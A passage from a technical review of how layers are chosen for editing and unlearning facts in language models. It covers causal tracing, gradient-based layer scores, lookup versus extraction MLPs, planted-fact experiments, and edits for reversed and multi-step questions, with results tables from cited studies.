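2. The smallest change that lowers this loss by δ therefore has length δ/‖g′‖.
3. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so ‖g′‖ is at least φ/G, where G is the largest ‖g‖ in any layer.
4. The smallest sufficient change is therefore no longer than δG/φ, and a higher score guarantees a smaller one.

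The steps are correct, but they don't give a reason to use the old answer's gradient. Step 2 already gives the exact length, which depends only on g′. If the aim is a small weight change, ranking layers by ‖g′‖ is the better rule, and it would select layer B in the example.

The experiments give only thin support for the full score, because including the old answer helped in just one of the three models. On WikiBio, ranking by ‖g′‖ alone gave exactly the same results as the full score in Llama-2-7B and Gemma3-12B. In GPT-2 XL it did much worse, with an overall score of 0.49 against 0.73 for the full score.

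A high score also doesn't show that a layer can separate the two answers. When the gradients for the two answers point in similar directions, a small step that makes the new answer more probable does the same for the old one. A layer that promotes city names in general could score well on an edit from Seattle to Glasgow.

Before choosing the highest-scoring remaining layer, the researchers discard layers whose scores lie more than one interquartile range outside the middle half of the scores. For some tasks they tightened this cutoff to half an interquartile range. The method may therefore not select the layer with the highest raw score, and a user should check whether a different cutoff changes the choice.

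### How much the gradient score gains

In GPT-2 XL, editing layers chosen by the gradient score gave an overall score 1.94 percent higher than editing layers chosen by the average trace, averaged across four datasets and three editing methods. The gradient score's layers beat random layers by 8.69 percent, averaged over the three models, but that comparison used only zsRE and three random layers per model. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points. On the same zsRE test, the average trace's layers beat random layers by about 6.1 percent, so tracing provides most of the gain over random layers.

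Comparing rewrite accuracy under R-ROME shows where the choice matters:

| Model and dataset | Average trace | Gradient score | Trial on held-out facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL, zsRE | 96.7 | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 94.2 | 95.9 | 98.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 68.9 | 74.8 | 82.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, zsRE | 95.9 | 96.3 | 96.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, WikiBio | 88.2 | 95.6 | 98.4 |
| Gemma3-12B, zsRE | 85.8 | 95.4 | 93.3 |
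| Gemma3-12B, WikiBio | 68.2 | 81.2 | 85.4 |

The trial beat the gradient score in six of the seven rows, by almost 8 points for GPT-2 XL on WikiBio, but it had an advantage because it selected layers by the same measure used here. The gradient score was 30 to 60 times faster, so it is a good way to narrow the candidates before a smaller trial.

Choosing the layer by gradient score can also reduce specificity. For Gemma3-12B on zsRE, editing the layer it selected gave much better rewrite accuracy than editing the traced layer, but locality fell from 94.2 to 77.4 percent. The overall score, which averages the measures, still rose. The gradient score also doesn't always beat tracing. On WikiRecent, a dataset of recent facts, the traced layer was marginally ahead in Llama-2-7B. In GPT-2 XL, an older method that uses only the new answer's gradient beat both.

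### Audio-language and multimodal models

Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, extended tracing to spoken prompts. They used Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, in which an audio encoder feeds a language model. They converted factual prompts to speech, added noise to the stretch of audio containing the subject's name, and restored nine neighboring layers at a time. They then edited the three layers with the largest average effects, separately for each part of the model and for the first and last words of the subject. The scores are harmonic means of efficacy, generalization and specificity, with layer numbers in brackets.

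| Part and subject word | Largest effect | Second largest | Third largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audio encoder, first word | 71.7 (29) | 73.3 (28) | 73.3 (27) |
| Audio encoder, last word | 71.1 (29) | 70.8 (28) | 68.5 (27) |
| Language model, first word | 51.8 (2) | 32.3 (1) | 51.5 (7) |
| Language model, last word | 56.5 (12) | 57.6 (10) | 63.9 (8) |

Chung and colleagues conclude that layers and words with larger tracing effects gave better edits. This holds for the words in the audio encoder, where the first word had the larger effect and the better scores. For layers, however, scores follow the order of the tracing effects in only one of the four rows, and editing layer 1 of the language model, which ranked second in its row, scored barely above the unedited model's 29.1. The researchers also edited no layers with small effects as a control, so the results don't show whether tracing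 helped to find the good layers in the encoder or whether most of its layers would have worked.

For models that take images as well as text, tracing every fact is very slow because an image adds many tokens. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* gives two figures for the time needed to trace one item, about 6.5 and 9.5 minutes. The alternative method it proposes takes 4.66 milliseconds. At the prompt's last token, the method converts the state before and after each MLP into word probabilities and measures how much the MLP raises the log-probability of the new answer. For each input, it then selects the highest-scoring layers from the second half of the model.

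| Layers edited | Basic success | Generalization to rephrased questions | Fine-grained generalization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last three | 94.8 | 93.1 | 70.9 |
| Traced | 95.2 | 93.3 | 75.0 |
| Chosen for each input | 96.0 | 91.1 | 76.3 |

Editing the traced layers worked almost as well as editing layers chosen for each input, and worked better on rephrased questions. The paper labels these results as Gemma3's, but the numbers for the last three layers are identical to those it reports elsewhere for InternVL3.5, so the label is probably wrong. The paper doesn't test layers picked at random from the second half of the model, which would show whether choosing for each input helps beyond avoiding the last layers.

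The encouraging results for tracing all concern averages, and none of this work repeats the test of whether a fact's own trace predicts how well an edit to that fact succeeds. Chung and colleagues compare averages, as does the work on masked diffusion models. The multimodal editor chooses layers for each input separately, but its score isn't a trace, and the paper reports only averages over the test set. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* finds the best layer for each fact by trial, but compares it with a fixed layer rather than with that fact's trace.

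The trace can also peak at the wrong token for an edit. In DiffuGPT-m, a small masked diffusion model, the average trace peaked at the first token of the subject. Edits at that token succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent at the last subject token.

### A procedure for choosing a layer

For an editor such as ROME that changes one layer, the evidence supports a short trial on a list of candidates:

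1. Collect about 200 facts of the kind you plan to edit, with answers of similar length, and set half of them aside for the final test.
2. Rank the layers by gradient score, or by an average trace at the last subject token. For a trace, drop facts whose probability barely falls under noise.
3. Make a list of about eight layers. Include the top few, the inherited default, and two or three low-scoring layers from other parts of the model as a check on the ranking.
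4. Edit each of the first 100 facts at every layer on the list, and restore the original weights after each edit. At two seconds per edit, this takes under half an hour, plus the time for testing.
5. Discard layers where efficacy or generalization is clearly below the best. Among the rest, choose the one with the highest specificity on prompts about similar subjects.
6. Repeat the choice on two random halves of the 100 facts. If the winner changes but the scores are within a few points of each other, take a layer from the middle of the good range. If the scores differ widely, add more facts.
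7. Test the chosen layer and the inherited default on the 100 facts you set aside. If the default does equally well, keep it, since that makes the results easier to compare with other work.

If a low-scoring layer does as well as the top-ranked ones in step 4, the ranking isn't informative for that model, and it's worth testing every layer. For MEMIT and other editors that change a band of layers, the same steps apply to windows of neighboring layers.

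The trial should also match the number of edits planned, because LOKI's choice of layers helped AlphaEdit substantially only in the run of 1,000 edits. Someone who expects to make thousands of edits should compare the last two or three candidates again after a run of that length, without restoring the weights between edits.

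## Editing where the fact is looked up

A held-out trial finds the layer whose edits give the best answers on the trial's prompts, but it can't show whether the old fact is still in the model and could be elicited by a different question. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that localization helps with this problem if it finds the right stage of recall, and that output-based tracing tends to find the wrong one.

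Causal tracing and attribution patching are output-based, meaning they score a component only by its effect on the final answer. Components in the extraction stage write almost directly to the answer and serve many facts, so they should score highly. Lookup MLPs affect the answer more diffusely, through later components. Suppose fine-tuning changes only extraction components until the model no longer completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The state at "Jordan" may still contain basketball, so a differently worded question could retrieve it by another route, and a little retraining could restore the original one. Editing the lookup MLPs instead should keep the attribute from entering the residual stream.

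### Finding the lookup MLPs

For facts about athletes, Guo and colleagues reused *Fact Finding*'s set of 1,567 players from three sports. They trained a probe after every layer to predict the player's sport and chose the layers where its accuracy rose sharply. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Some attention heads after layer 2 also affected the probe's accuracy, but the researchers left them out, relying on earlier evidence that MLPs do most of the lookup.

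CounterFact's answers don't fall into a few categories, so a probe of this kind won't work there. The researchers used path patching twice instead:

1. They patched each attention head and MLP directly into the output. Those that strongly changed the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one made up the extraction mechanism.
2. They patched each MLP into that mechanism and kept the MLPs that changed the logit difference by more than 0.02.

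Like an ordinary trace, the second step measures an effect on the answer, but it counts only the part of the effect that passes through the extraction components.

### The same edit in different places

The researchers edited 16 or 64 facts at a time by fine-tuning, and let training change only the selected components. The loss rewarded the new answer on the edited facts, the correct answer on other facts, and good predictions on ordinary text. They compared these selections:

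- the lookup MLPs;
- the top components by causal tracing or attribution patching, with versions limited to MLPs;
- random components, or random MLPs;
- all MLPs;
- the whole model.

The lookup, traced and random selections had the same number of parameters. In the main task, the edit changed each chosen athlete's sport to one of the other two.

All the selections did about equally well when tested on the wording used for the edit. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME succeeded at nearly every layer of GPT-J. The selections differed on harder tests.

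The first test used multiple-choice questions. Only edits to the lookup MLPs carried over meaningfully to these questions. After those edits, the model chose the new sport at a rate more than 40 percentage points higher than after any other edit.

The second test measured relearning. The researchers retrained the edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then asked it about the other half. The model gave the original sport for up to 63 percent of them after edits to traced components, compared with about 20 percent after edits to lookup MLPs. Guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time, so 63 percent is a partial recovery, while 20 percent means the model mostly kept its new answers.

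They also trained probes on athletes they hadn't edited and applied them to those they had. After edits to traced components, the probes could still read the original sport in early layers with almost 100 percent accuracy. They read it least often after lookup edits. But a weight change at layer 20 can't alter a state at layer 10, so wherever tracing picked late layers, the early probes were bound to find the old sport. The result confirms that such an edit leaves the old fact readable, but it adds little independent evidence because it follows from the position of the edit.

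### Controls that nearly keep up

Editing the lookup components also did best on relearning when the researchers included every control, but editing the whole model, all MLPs, random components or random MLPs was competitive. In Gemma-2-9B, several of these controls also matched it on the probes. In a third attack on that model, the researchers optimized a few artificial prompt vectors to bring back the old answers for half the athletes. After edits to the traced components, these vectors also brought back the old answers for over 60 percent of the other half. The figure stayed under 40 percent after edits to the lookup MLPs, but also after edits to all MLPs or the whole model. These tests show most clearly that edits should avoid the traced components, and it is much less clear that one has to find the lookup MLPs.

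The gaps can be large, as in a related experiment where the researchers made the models forget the sport of every basketball player. Lower is better in the first two columns. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge, included to detect damage.

| Weights changed | Still answers basketball, original wording | Still answers basketball, multiple choice | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
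| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Editing lookup MLPs scored more than 65 points higher than editing traced components, but less than 9 points higher than editing the whole model. The result for random components is weak evidence about location, since forgetting failed even on the original wording. Tuning may have caused this, because the best learning rate depended heavily on which components were selected. Guo and colleagues searched for it only for lookup MLPs, causal tracing and the whole model, and reused one of those settings for the other selections.

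Moving all the players of one sport to golf produced about equal results for most selections, with the lookup selection slightly ahead on multiple choice. Relearning was not a useful test here because a model retrained on half the basketball players can answer "basketball" for the rest. Every selection regained 100 percent.

On CounterFact, lookup edits again did best on multiple-choice questions. They usually did best on paraphrases too, although editing random components worked better when the researchers edited 64 facts in four successive batches. Relearning recovered at most 7 percent whichever components were edited, so it couldn't distinguish between the selection methods. The multiple-choice advantage is the most solid finding because it appears on both datasets, while the relearning result depends on one task with three possible answers.

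### Did the trace really pick extraction?

Attribution patching favored late MLPs in all three models. Causal tracing also favored them in Gemma-7B, but in Gemma-2-9B it gave high scores to some of the lookup MLPs. For 16 CounterFact facts, Guo and colleagues list how much of each mechanism the selected components contained. The matrix sizes match Gemma-2-9B.

| Selection | Share of extraction heads | Share of extraction MLPs | Share of lookup MLPs |
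| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution patching | 50.0% | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Causal tracing | 30.0% | 30.0% | 36.4% |

So in this model causal tracing had no preference for extraction.

Guo and colleagues also used the trace differently from ROME. They gave each component a single score, with no separate score for the last subject token, so late components that act at the end of the prompt can outrank early ones that act on the name. For ROME, Meng and colleagues chose their layer from the early site alone. Kwon and colleagues traced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last subject token and picked out layers 3 to 8, close to the layers 2 to 8 where Guo and colleagues used probes to locate the lookup stage of Llama-3-8B. MEMIT-style editors were already working in about the right place for that model. The criticism applies to ranking all of a model's components by their effect on the output, and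 much less to an average trace read at the end of the subject's name.

The experiments don't show that a ROME edit in those layers would be equally robust. Fine-tuning can change every matrix in several MLPs, while ROME changes only one matrix and might outweigh the old attribute without removing it. Locating the lookup also takes manual work for each model, including judging where a probe's accuracy "rapidly" increases and choosing a cutoff for the patching scores.

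### How far this answers Hase and colleagues

Guo and colleagues present their results as qualifying the claim that localization doesn't help editing. The two teams largely agree about tracing itself. Editing the components that output-based methods selected was often no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes worse.

The studies differ in two ways. Hase and colleagues asked whether a fact's own trace predicts how well an edit to that fact works, while Guo and colleagues chose components for a whole set of facts and compared average results. The advantage of editing lookup MLPs also appears when the question format changes and after retraining, neither of which Hase and colleagues tested. Both findings can be true, because the new answer can be easy to insert almost anywhere even if the old one is harder to recover after edits in some places than in others. Extending the result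 to single facts would require testing whether, for a fact with a strong lookup effect at layer 5, say, an edit at that layer makes the old answer harder to recover than an edit elsewhere.

### Facts planted in known weights

Nobody knows which weights store a fact that a model learned in ordinary training, so a localized edit that fails might mean only that the localization was wrong. Two teams removed this uncertainty by choosing in advance where a model would store certain information. They reached opposite conclusions about whether knowing the location helps with editing.

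In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct on 90 percent of a set of question-answer pairs about invented authors. They then trained each model on the remaining 10 percent, changing only a random tenth of its MLP value vectors (the vectors that the second matrix adds to the output). Finally, they tried to remove those last pairs by changing either the same vectors or a different random tenth.

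Knowing the true location gave no detectable advantage. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, every p-value was above 0.3. One measure, the trade-off between forgetting the target pairs and keeping the others, ranged from about 0.44 to 0.64. The average gap between the true and the wrong location was at most 0.018. Five random seeds are too few to rule out a small benefit, but a large one would have shown up.

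This is good evidence that unlearning doesn't need the exact vectors, but it doesn't count against the lookup stage, because both regions were scattered across the whole model and so included about the same share of early MLPs. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether retraining on related data would bring back the forgotten answers.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test. The researchers inserted personal details of synthetic people into models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the profiles into six groups, and inserting each group could change only its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the model on other personal details that it had memorized, prompted it 200 times per person, and counted how many of 100 supposedly forgotten people had details leak at least once.

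For email addresses, a simple gradient method restricted to the weights that stored the target leaked least. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which localizes with gradients, leaked for a large share of the people. SimNPO, which may change any weight, was in between. Boglioni and colleagues measured precision as how often a weight that stored the target scored higher for change than one that didn't, where 0.5 is chance. In the smaller model, SimNPO scored best of the three ordinary methods, at 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the restricted method.

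These results favor precise localization, with some reservations. For phone numbers and driver's licenses, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the informed method did. AlphaEdit had also produced the least forgetting before the attack, so some of its leakage reflects incomplete unlearning. The researchers ran no causal trace, so they chose AlphaEdit's layers based on earlier advice to edit the early-to-middle part of a model. Also, no method that works by choosing a layer can succeed when a fact is scattered over random weights in nearly every layer.

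The main gap is that the researchers compared the informed method with methods that use different objectives, but not with the same method confined to a random 5 percent of the weights. Lee and colleagues included that control but did not test a retraining attack. An experiment with both would show whether the true location matters for permanent removal, even if it doesn't matter for the immediate trade-off.

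### Earlier and later storage

Other work on unlearning supports parts of Guo and colleagues' account. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's hidden states before and after unlearning and found that they were very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only later. This is what we would expect if ordinary unlearning mostly disturbs extraction, though similar states don't prove that the knowledge is intact. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) found that unlearning worked poorly when it could change only the last two layers, even though gradients there were large. *KUDA* (2026) balanced forgetting and general ability better at layers where MLPs had large causal effects than at layers where attention had them, which suggests that an output-based score can still be useful when it separates MLPs from attention.

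However, the lookup MLPs may be too late a place to edit. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) reports that the token embeddings already contain some knowledge about a concept before any MLP has run. When a model edited with existing methods is retrained, it can regain some accuracy. Across 18 concepts, editing the embeddings as well reduced this regained accuracy by up to 33 percent. The paper studied broad concepts rather than single facts, but the embeddings of an athlete's surname could plausibly carry some information about a sport in the same way.

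There may also be other places where the fact is looked up. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned four models on made-up facts about which actors appeared together in films. It then ran the original model, switching to the fine-tuned weights only at chosen tokens. Switching weights keeps the incoming hidden state and changes only how the model processes it, whereas patching replaces the state itself.

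Using the new weights at the first actor's name and at the prompt's last token restored nearly all of the fine-tuned performance, while using them everywhere else restored almost none. The name alone was sometimes enough, which fits the lookup account. But the last token alone could also be enough, and this second pathway was much stronger in the Gemma and Llama 3 models than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. The second pathway depended on attention's output matrix and on MLPs near the end of the network.

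For a fact that a model learned in fine-tuning, changing only the early MLPs could therefore leave a working copy in the late ones. Guo and colleagues edited facts from the original training, which Nief and colleagues didn't study, so the two results don't conflict directly. Nief and colleagues' method does test weights, which are what an edit changes. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combines similar weight transplants with causal tracing to choose the MLPs from which to remove people's identities in models that take both images and text.

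### Editing both stages

If the answer depends on early and late components, an editor can change both. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, object that a trace follows only the old answer. They instead converted LLaMA-7B's hidden states into word rankings for 10,000 prompts and compared the ranks of the old and new answers layer by layer:

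- In the low layers, at the end of the subject's name, the old answer rose in rank and the new one barely moved.
- In the middle layers, at the end of the prompt, both rose. Attention seems to bring in any answer that fits the relation, so the researchers saw no need to edit there.
- In the early part of the high layers, the old answer gained probability while the new one fell back.

Their editor, JEEP, applies MEMIT's formula to MLPs in the low layers and again in the high layers. It optimizes the two target vectors together so that they don't work against each other, and it allows larger changes in the low layers. These are the results after 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-7B:

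| Layers edited | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low only | 98.4 | 80.6 | 76.3 | 84.1 |
| High only | 89.8 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 66.3 |
| Both, with targets optimized separately | 98.2 | 83.3 | 72.5 | 83.3 |
| Both, with targets optimized together | 99.8 | 85.4 | 75.7 | 85.9 |

Most of the score comes from editing the low layers. Editing the high layers as well adds 1.8 points, but part of that gain comes from dividing the edit less evenly among the low layers. Without that change, editing both scores 85.4. Shi and colleagues also show that an uncoordinated second edit can cancel the benefit.

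*Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) divides the edit by module instead of by depth. It treats attention as a second associative memory and updates both attention and the MLPs in proportion to their measured importance.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) makes the strongest case for the later components. It measures how much each component contributes to the new answer before and after edits by ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and prompting. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, the gain after successful edits came mainly from attention in the middle and late layers. But in GPT-2 XL, ROME had changed only an early-to-middle MLP. Later attention copies the new attribute from the subject to the end of the prompt, so the measurement attributes the gain to attention. Guo and colleagues describe the same limitation in output-based tracing.

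It still led to an effective way of changing answers. Cao and colleagues built a method that alters activations in those later layers whenever a detector flags a prompt as being about the edited fact. On 120 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, its edits carried over to 93 percent of paraphrases, compared with 80 percent for ROME, with nearly equal specificity. On a second dataset of well-known subjects, it made the edit itself less reliably, with 80 percent accuracy compared with ROME's 96. The method changes no weights, so the old fact remains in the model and returns whenever the detector misses a relevant prompt. JEEP rewrites weights in both stages, but Shi and colleagues didn't test it with multiple-choice questions or retraining, so it isn't known whether the second edit makes the old answer harder to recover.

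## Facts the model reaches by more than one route

The traces so far used prompts that give the subject and leave out the object, such as "The capital of France is". A model may also need the same fact when the prompt gives the object and leaves out the subject, or when the model has to work out the subject first. The computation for these prompts can go through other tokens and layers. A trace of the direct prompt doesn't measure that computation, so the model may still use the old fact for these prompts after an edit based on the trace.

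### From Apple to Tim Cook

The update formula explains why Meng and colleagues need separate edits for "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". An edit to the first sentence takes its key from the last token of "Tim Cook" and mostly affects similar keys. The prompt "The CEO of Apple is" doesn't contain Cook's name, so the lookup starts from "Apple", whose key probably has little in common with the edited one. A trace of the first sentence doesn't show this, because it damages and restores states only in that sentence.

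Ordinary training has the same limitation. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 wordings. The model was right 96.7 percent of the time when a new prompt gave the description and asked for the name, as in training, but 0.1 percent of the time when the prompt gave the name and asked for the description. For facts learned with the name first, prompting with the description made the correct name no more probable than a random one. Adding other facts to the training data in both orders didn't help.

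Their tentative explanation is that training on "A is B" changes the model's representation of A so that it predicts B, while nothing in that training step rewards changing the representation of B. ROME is designed to make much the same change.

"The Reversal Curse" also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent from those correct pairs, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data. Fine-tuning may also have taught GPT-4 to withhold personal information, although Llama models without such tuning showed the same gap.

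Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested nine editing methods on five models in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*. One of their edits makes Paris the capital of England, and the reverse question is "What is the capital of England?" After AlphaEdit changed Llama 3 8B, the model reproduced 98.45 percent of the edits in the forward direction and 0.88 percent in reverse. Most methods didn't make the desired reverse answer more probable. The test is demanding because the researchers kept only edits where the model could already give the old reverse answer, here London. But when they put the new fact in the prompt instead of in the weights, the model answered 51.78 percent of the reverse questions correctly, so it can often draw the inference from a sentence in its prompt.

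Later work suggests that the curse depends on how a model was trained:

- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80 percent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero.
- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once with the word order reversed but names left intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of compute.
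- Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, found that training on a dataset of relations can produce a bilinear structure. Roughly, one matrix then links subject and object vectors and works from either side. In models with this structure, an edit carried over to the reverse fact and to facts that depend on it.

None of this helps someone who has to edit an existing model that lacks such a structure. The obvious remedy is to make a second edit in the other direction.

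Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, present an editor that makes both edits from one statement. They traced LLaDA-8B, which reads in both directions, and damaged the input by masking words instead of adding noise. The first attention layer copied the wording of the relation into the subject's position, and the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 then looked up the fact. Letting the subject's tokens attend only to the relation preserved 84 percent of that attention layer's effect. When they hid the subject and showed the object, the same process occurred at the object. The key in such a model therefore depends on the entity, the wording and the direction of the question.

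The editor creates many masked versions of the new statement, some hiding the object and others the subject. It averages the keys within each direction and writes one value per direction into the early MLPs. Accuracy on reverse questions rose from 22.4 to 63.2 percent in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3 to 83.6 percent in Dream-7B, while published editors for ordinary models gained less than three points. The editor writes both the forward and the reverse fact, so the model doesn't infer the reverse from the forward. The trace was useful because it covered both directions and showed that the object's position needed its own edit.

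### The second lookup

Completing the prompt "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is" requires the facts that the Eiffel Tower is in France and that the capital of France is Paris. France, which does not appear in the prompt, is called the bridge entity.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for both steps in six models, using questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They copied hidden states into a separate prompt that makes the model describe whatever entity a state represents. They checked the last token of the named entity ("Imagine") for the bridge entity (John Lennon), and the last token of the prompt for the final answer (Yoko Ono). These are the mean layers where each first became readable, for questions the model answered correctly:

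| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity, at the named entity | Final answer, at the last token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The second fact thus appears later in the network than the first, and at another token. This order is better established than the route by which information passes between the two tokens. In the simplest account, the bridge entity reaches the last token and the model looks up the second fact there. But in three of the six models, the final answer became readable at the last token earlier, on average, than the bridge entity did. This doesn't refute the account, because the averages cover different sets of questions.

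Biran and colleagues suspected that models often fail questions that combine two facts because the bridge entity appears too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the second fact. To test this, they took questions where the model knew both facts but answered wrongly, copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier layer at the same token, and let the model continue. For 32 to 66 percent of these questions, depending on the model and the token, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. These figures are generous because a single working pair counts as success, but they still suggest that early layers contain facts that later layers lack.

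This also explains why an edit to the early layers can miss the second fact. Suppose an editor changes the capital of France to Lyon in layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 8B, using the key at the word "France". The Eiffel Tower prompt doesn't contain that word. On the table's average, a representation of France becomes readable at "Tower" around layer 9, after the edited layers have run.

The Eiffel Tower question is also a flawed test because a model may go straight from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris", which often occur together, without using France. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the named entity or without the first relation. Removing such shortcuts from the model itself is harder, and editing the capital of France wouldn't affect them.

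### Editing the later layers

In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how the position of an edited fact in a two-step question affects accuracy. They edited layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J with PMET, a refinement of MEMIT. The model answered 64.29 percent of the questions correctly when the edited fact was the first step, but only 2.93 percent when it was the second.

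They place the second lookup in the MLPs of layers 17 to 21, at the prompt's last token. Part of their evidence is sound. Suppressing the bridge entity in the hidden state at layers 17 to 19 lowered the final answer's probability, and suppressing an unrelated word did not. The MLP experiment is less convincing. As they describe it, they removed the bridge entity from an MLP's output and then measured the answer's probability in that same output. This shows that the bridge entity and the answer are related within one vector, but not that the MLP used the bridge entity to look up the answer.

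The edits provide better evidence. Their method, IFMET, first makes the usual early edit. It then edits layers 16 to 20 at the last token, using a two-step prompt such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". They also tried leaving out parts of the procedure:

| Edits made | Two-step and longer questions | Direct question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PMET, early layers only | 15.9% | 88.2% |
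| IFMET, early and late layers | 28.4% | 99.6% |
| Late edit uses the direct prompt instead | 17.7% | 100.0% |
| Two-step prompt used on early layers instead | 15.1% | 99.6% |
| Late edit only | 23.1% | 66.6% |

The second edit helped only when it combined the late layers with a two-step prompt. The last row shows the opposite failure, in which an edit to the late layers alone often left the answer to the direct question unchanged.

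On MQuAKE-3K, a set of questions that each require two to four facts, IFMET raised accuracy from 17.0 to 31.0 percent when the model could write out intermediate steps. When the model couldn't write them out and the edited fact came last in the chain, accuracy rose from 6.5 to 33.4 percent. The model still gave the old answer to 24 percent of those questions, down from 42 percent, so the second edit missed some of the routes or failed to outweigh them.

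### Training on uses of the fact

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with other editors. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, ROME did better when the edited fact was the first step (16.7 percent) than when it was the second (7.8 percent). WISE, which adds new weights in a late layer, did better on the second step (67.4 percent) than on the first (49.9 percent). WISE beat ROME even on the first step, so depth isn't the only difference between them.

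Instead of choosing a layer, Yao and colleagues trained the model to use each new fact. If a person's citizenship changes to Japan, one exercise says that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and asks which page shows that person's country. This makes the new fact the first step. Other exercises make it the second, for example by identifying the person only by the color of their clothes. The training adjusts small added matrices (LoRA) in the MLPs of every layer. These are the results on MQuAKE-CF, a set of counterfactual edits with questions of the same kind:

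| Method | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MEMIT | 11.5% | 11.1% |
| ROME | 17.6% | 10.7% |
| IFMET | 23.2% | 25.7% |
| LoRA training on the plain facts | 27.6% | 24.9% |
| CaKE | 57.3% | 61.4% |

The most useful comparison is with plain LoRA training, which suggests that the exercises account for about 30 points in Llama and 36 in Qwen. Some of that gain may come from general practice at combining facts. Before any edit, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored only 27.0 percent, presumably on the original answers, so after training it combined new facts better than it had old ones. In Llama 3 70B Instruct, the exercises added less, with plain LoRA training reaching 53.2 percent and CaKE 65.4.

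Yao and colleagues studied where the two steps happen and used their findings in designing the exercises. They trained all the layers, so they didn't need the findings to choose which weights to change.

### Starting from the relation

A standard trace damages the subject, so it gives little evidence about where the model processes the relation. In *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*, Li, Chen and Wang (2024) traced how a GPT model names the relation between two entities in a sentence. They report large effects for MLPs in the early layers and the last layer, and for attention at the prompt's final token. In the subject trace of GPT-2 XL, by contrast, MLP effects peak in the middle layers.

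They then used this map to move ROME's edit from layer 17 to layer 5. Both edits worked almost perfectly on the original wording. On paraphrases, success was 41.07 percent at layer 5, 40.71 percent at layer 17 and 39.29 percent with no edit. The two layers differ by about two of the 560 test items. Neither edit generalized, so the result gives no reason to prefer the layer from the relation trace.

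The task also differs from recalling a fact. A typical prompt quotes a sentence about Manchester's regional airport and asks for the relation between the airport and Manchester, so the model can find the answer in the quoted sentence. The edit's "subject" is the word "relation", while the paraphrase says "relationship", which may be enough to change the key.

There is better evidence that models represent the relation separately. In two-step questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the representation of one relation at the last token with that of another, for example "official currency" with "capital". The answer changed accordingly in about 56 percent of cases in Llama 3 8B Instruct and 55 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Replacing the bridge entity worked in 85 and 97 percent of cases, respectively. These experiments changed activations, so they don't show that editing the weights there would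 work.

Such an edit would have trouble with specificity. In "The capital of France is", the words "capital of" come before "France", so an ordinary model's states at those words are the same for every country, and a change to what an MLP adds there can't be specific to France. When the relation follows the subject, its tokens can carry information about France, but the key would still have to distinguish France from every other country.

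### One edit and six prompts

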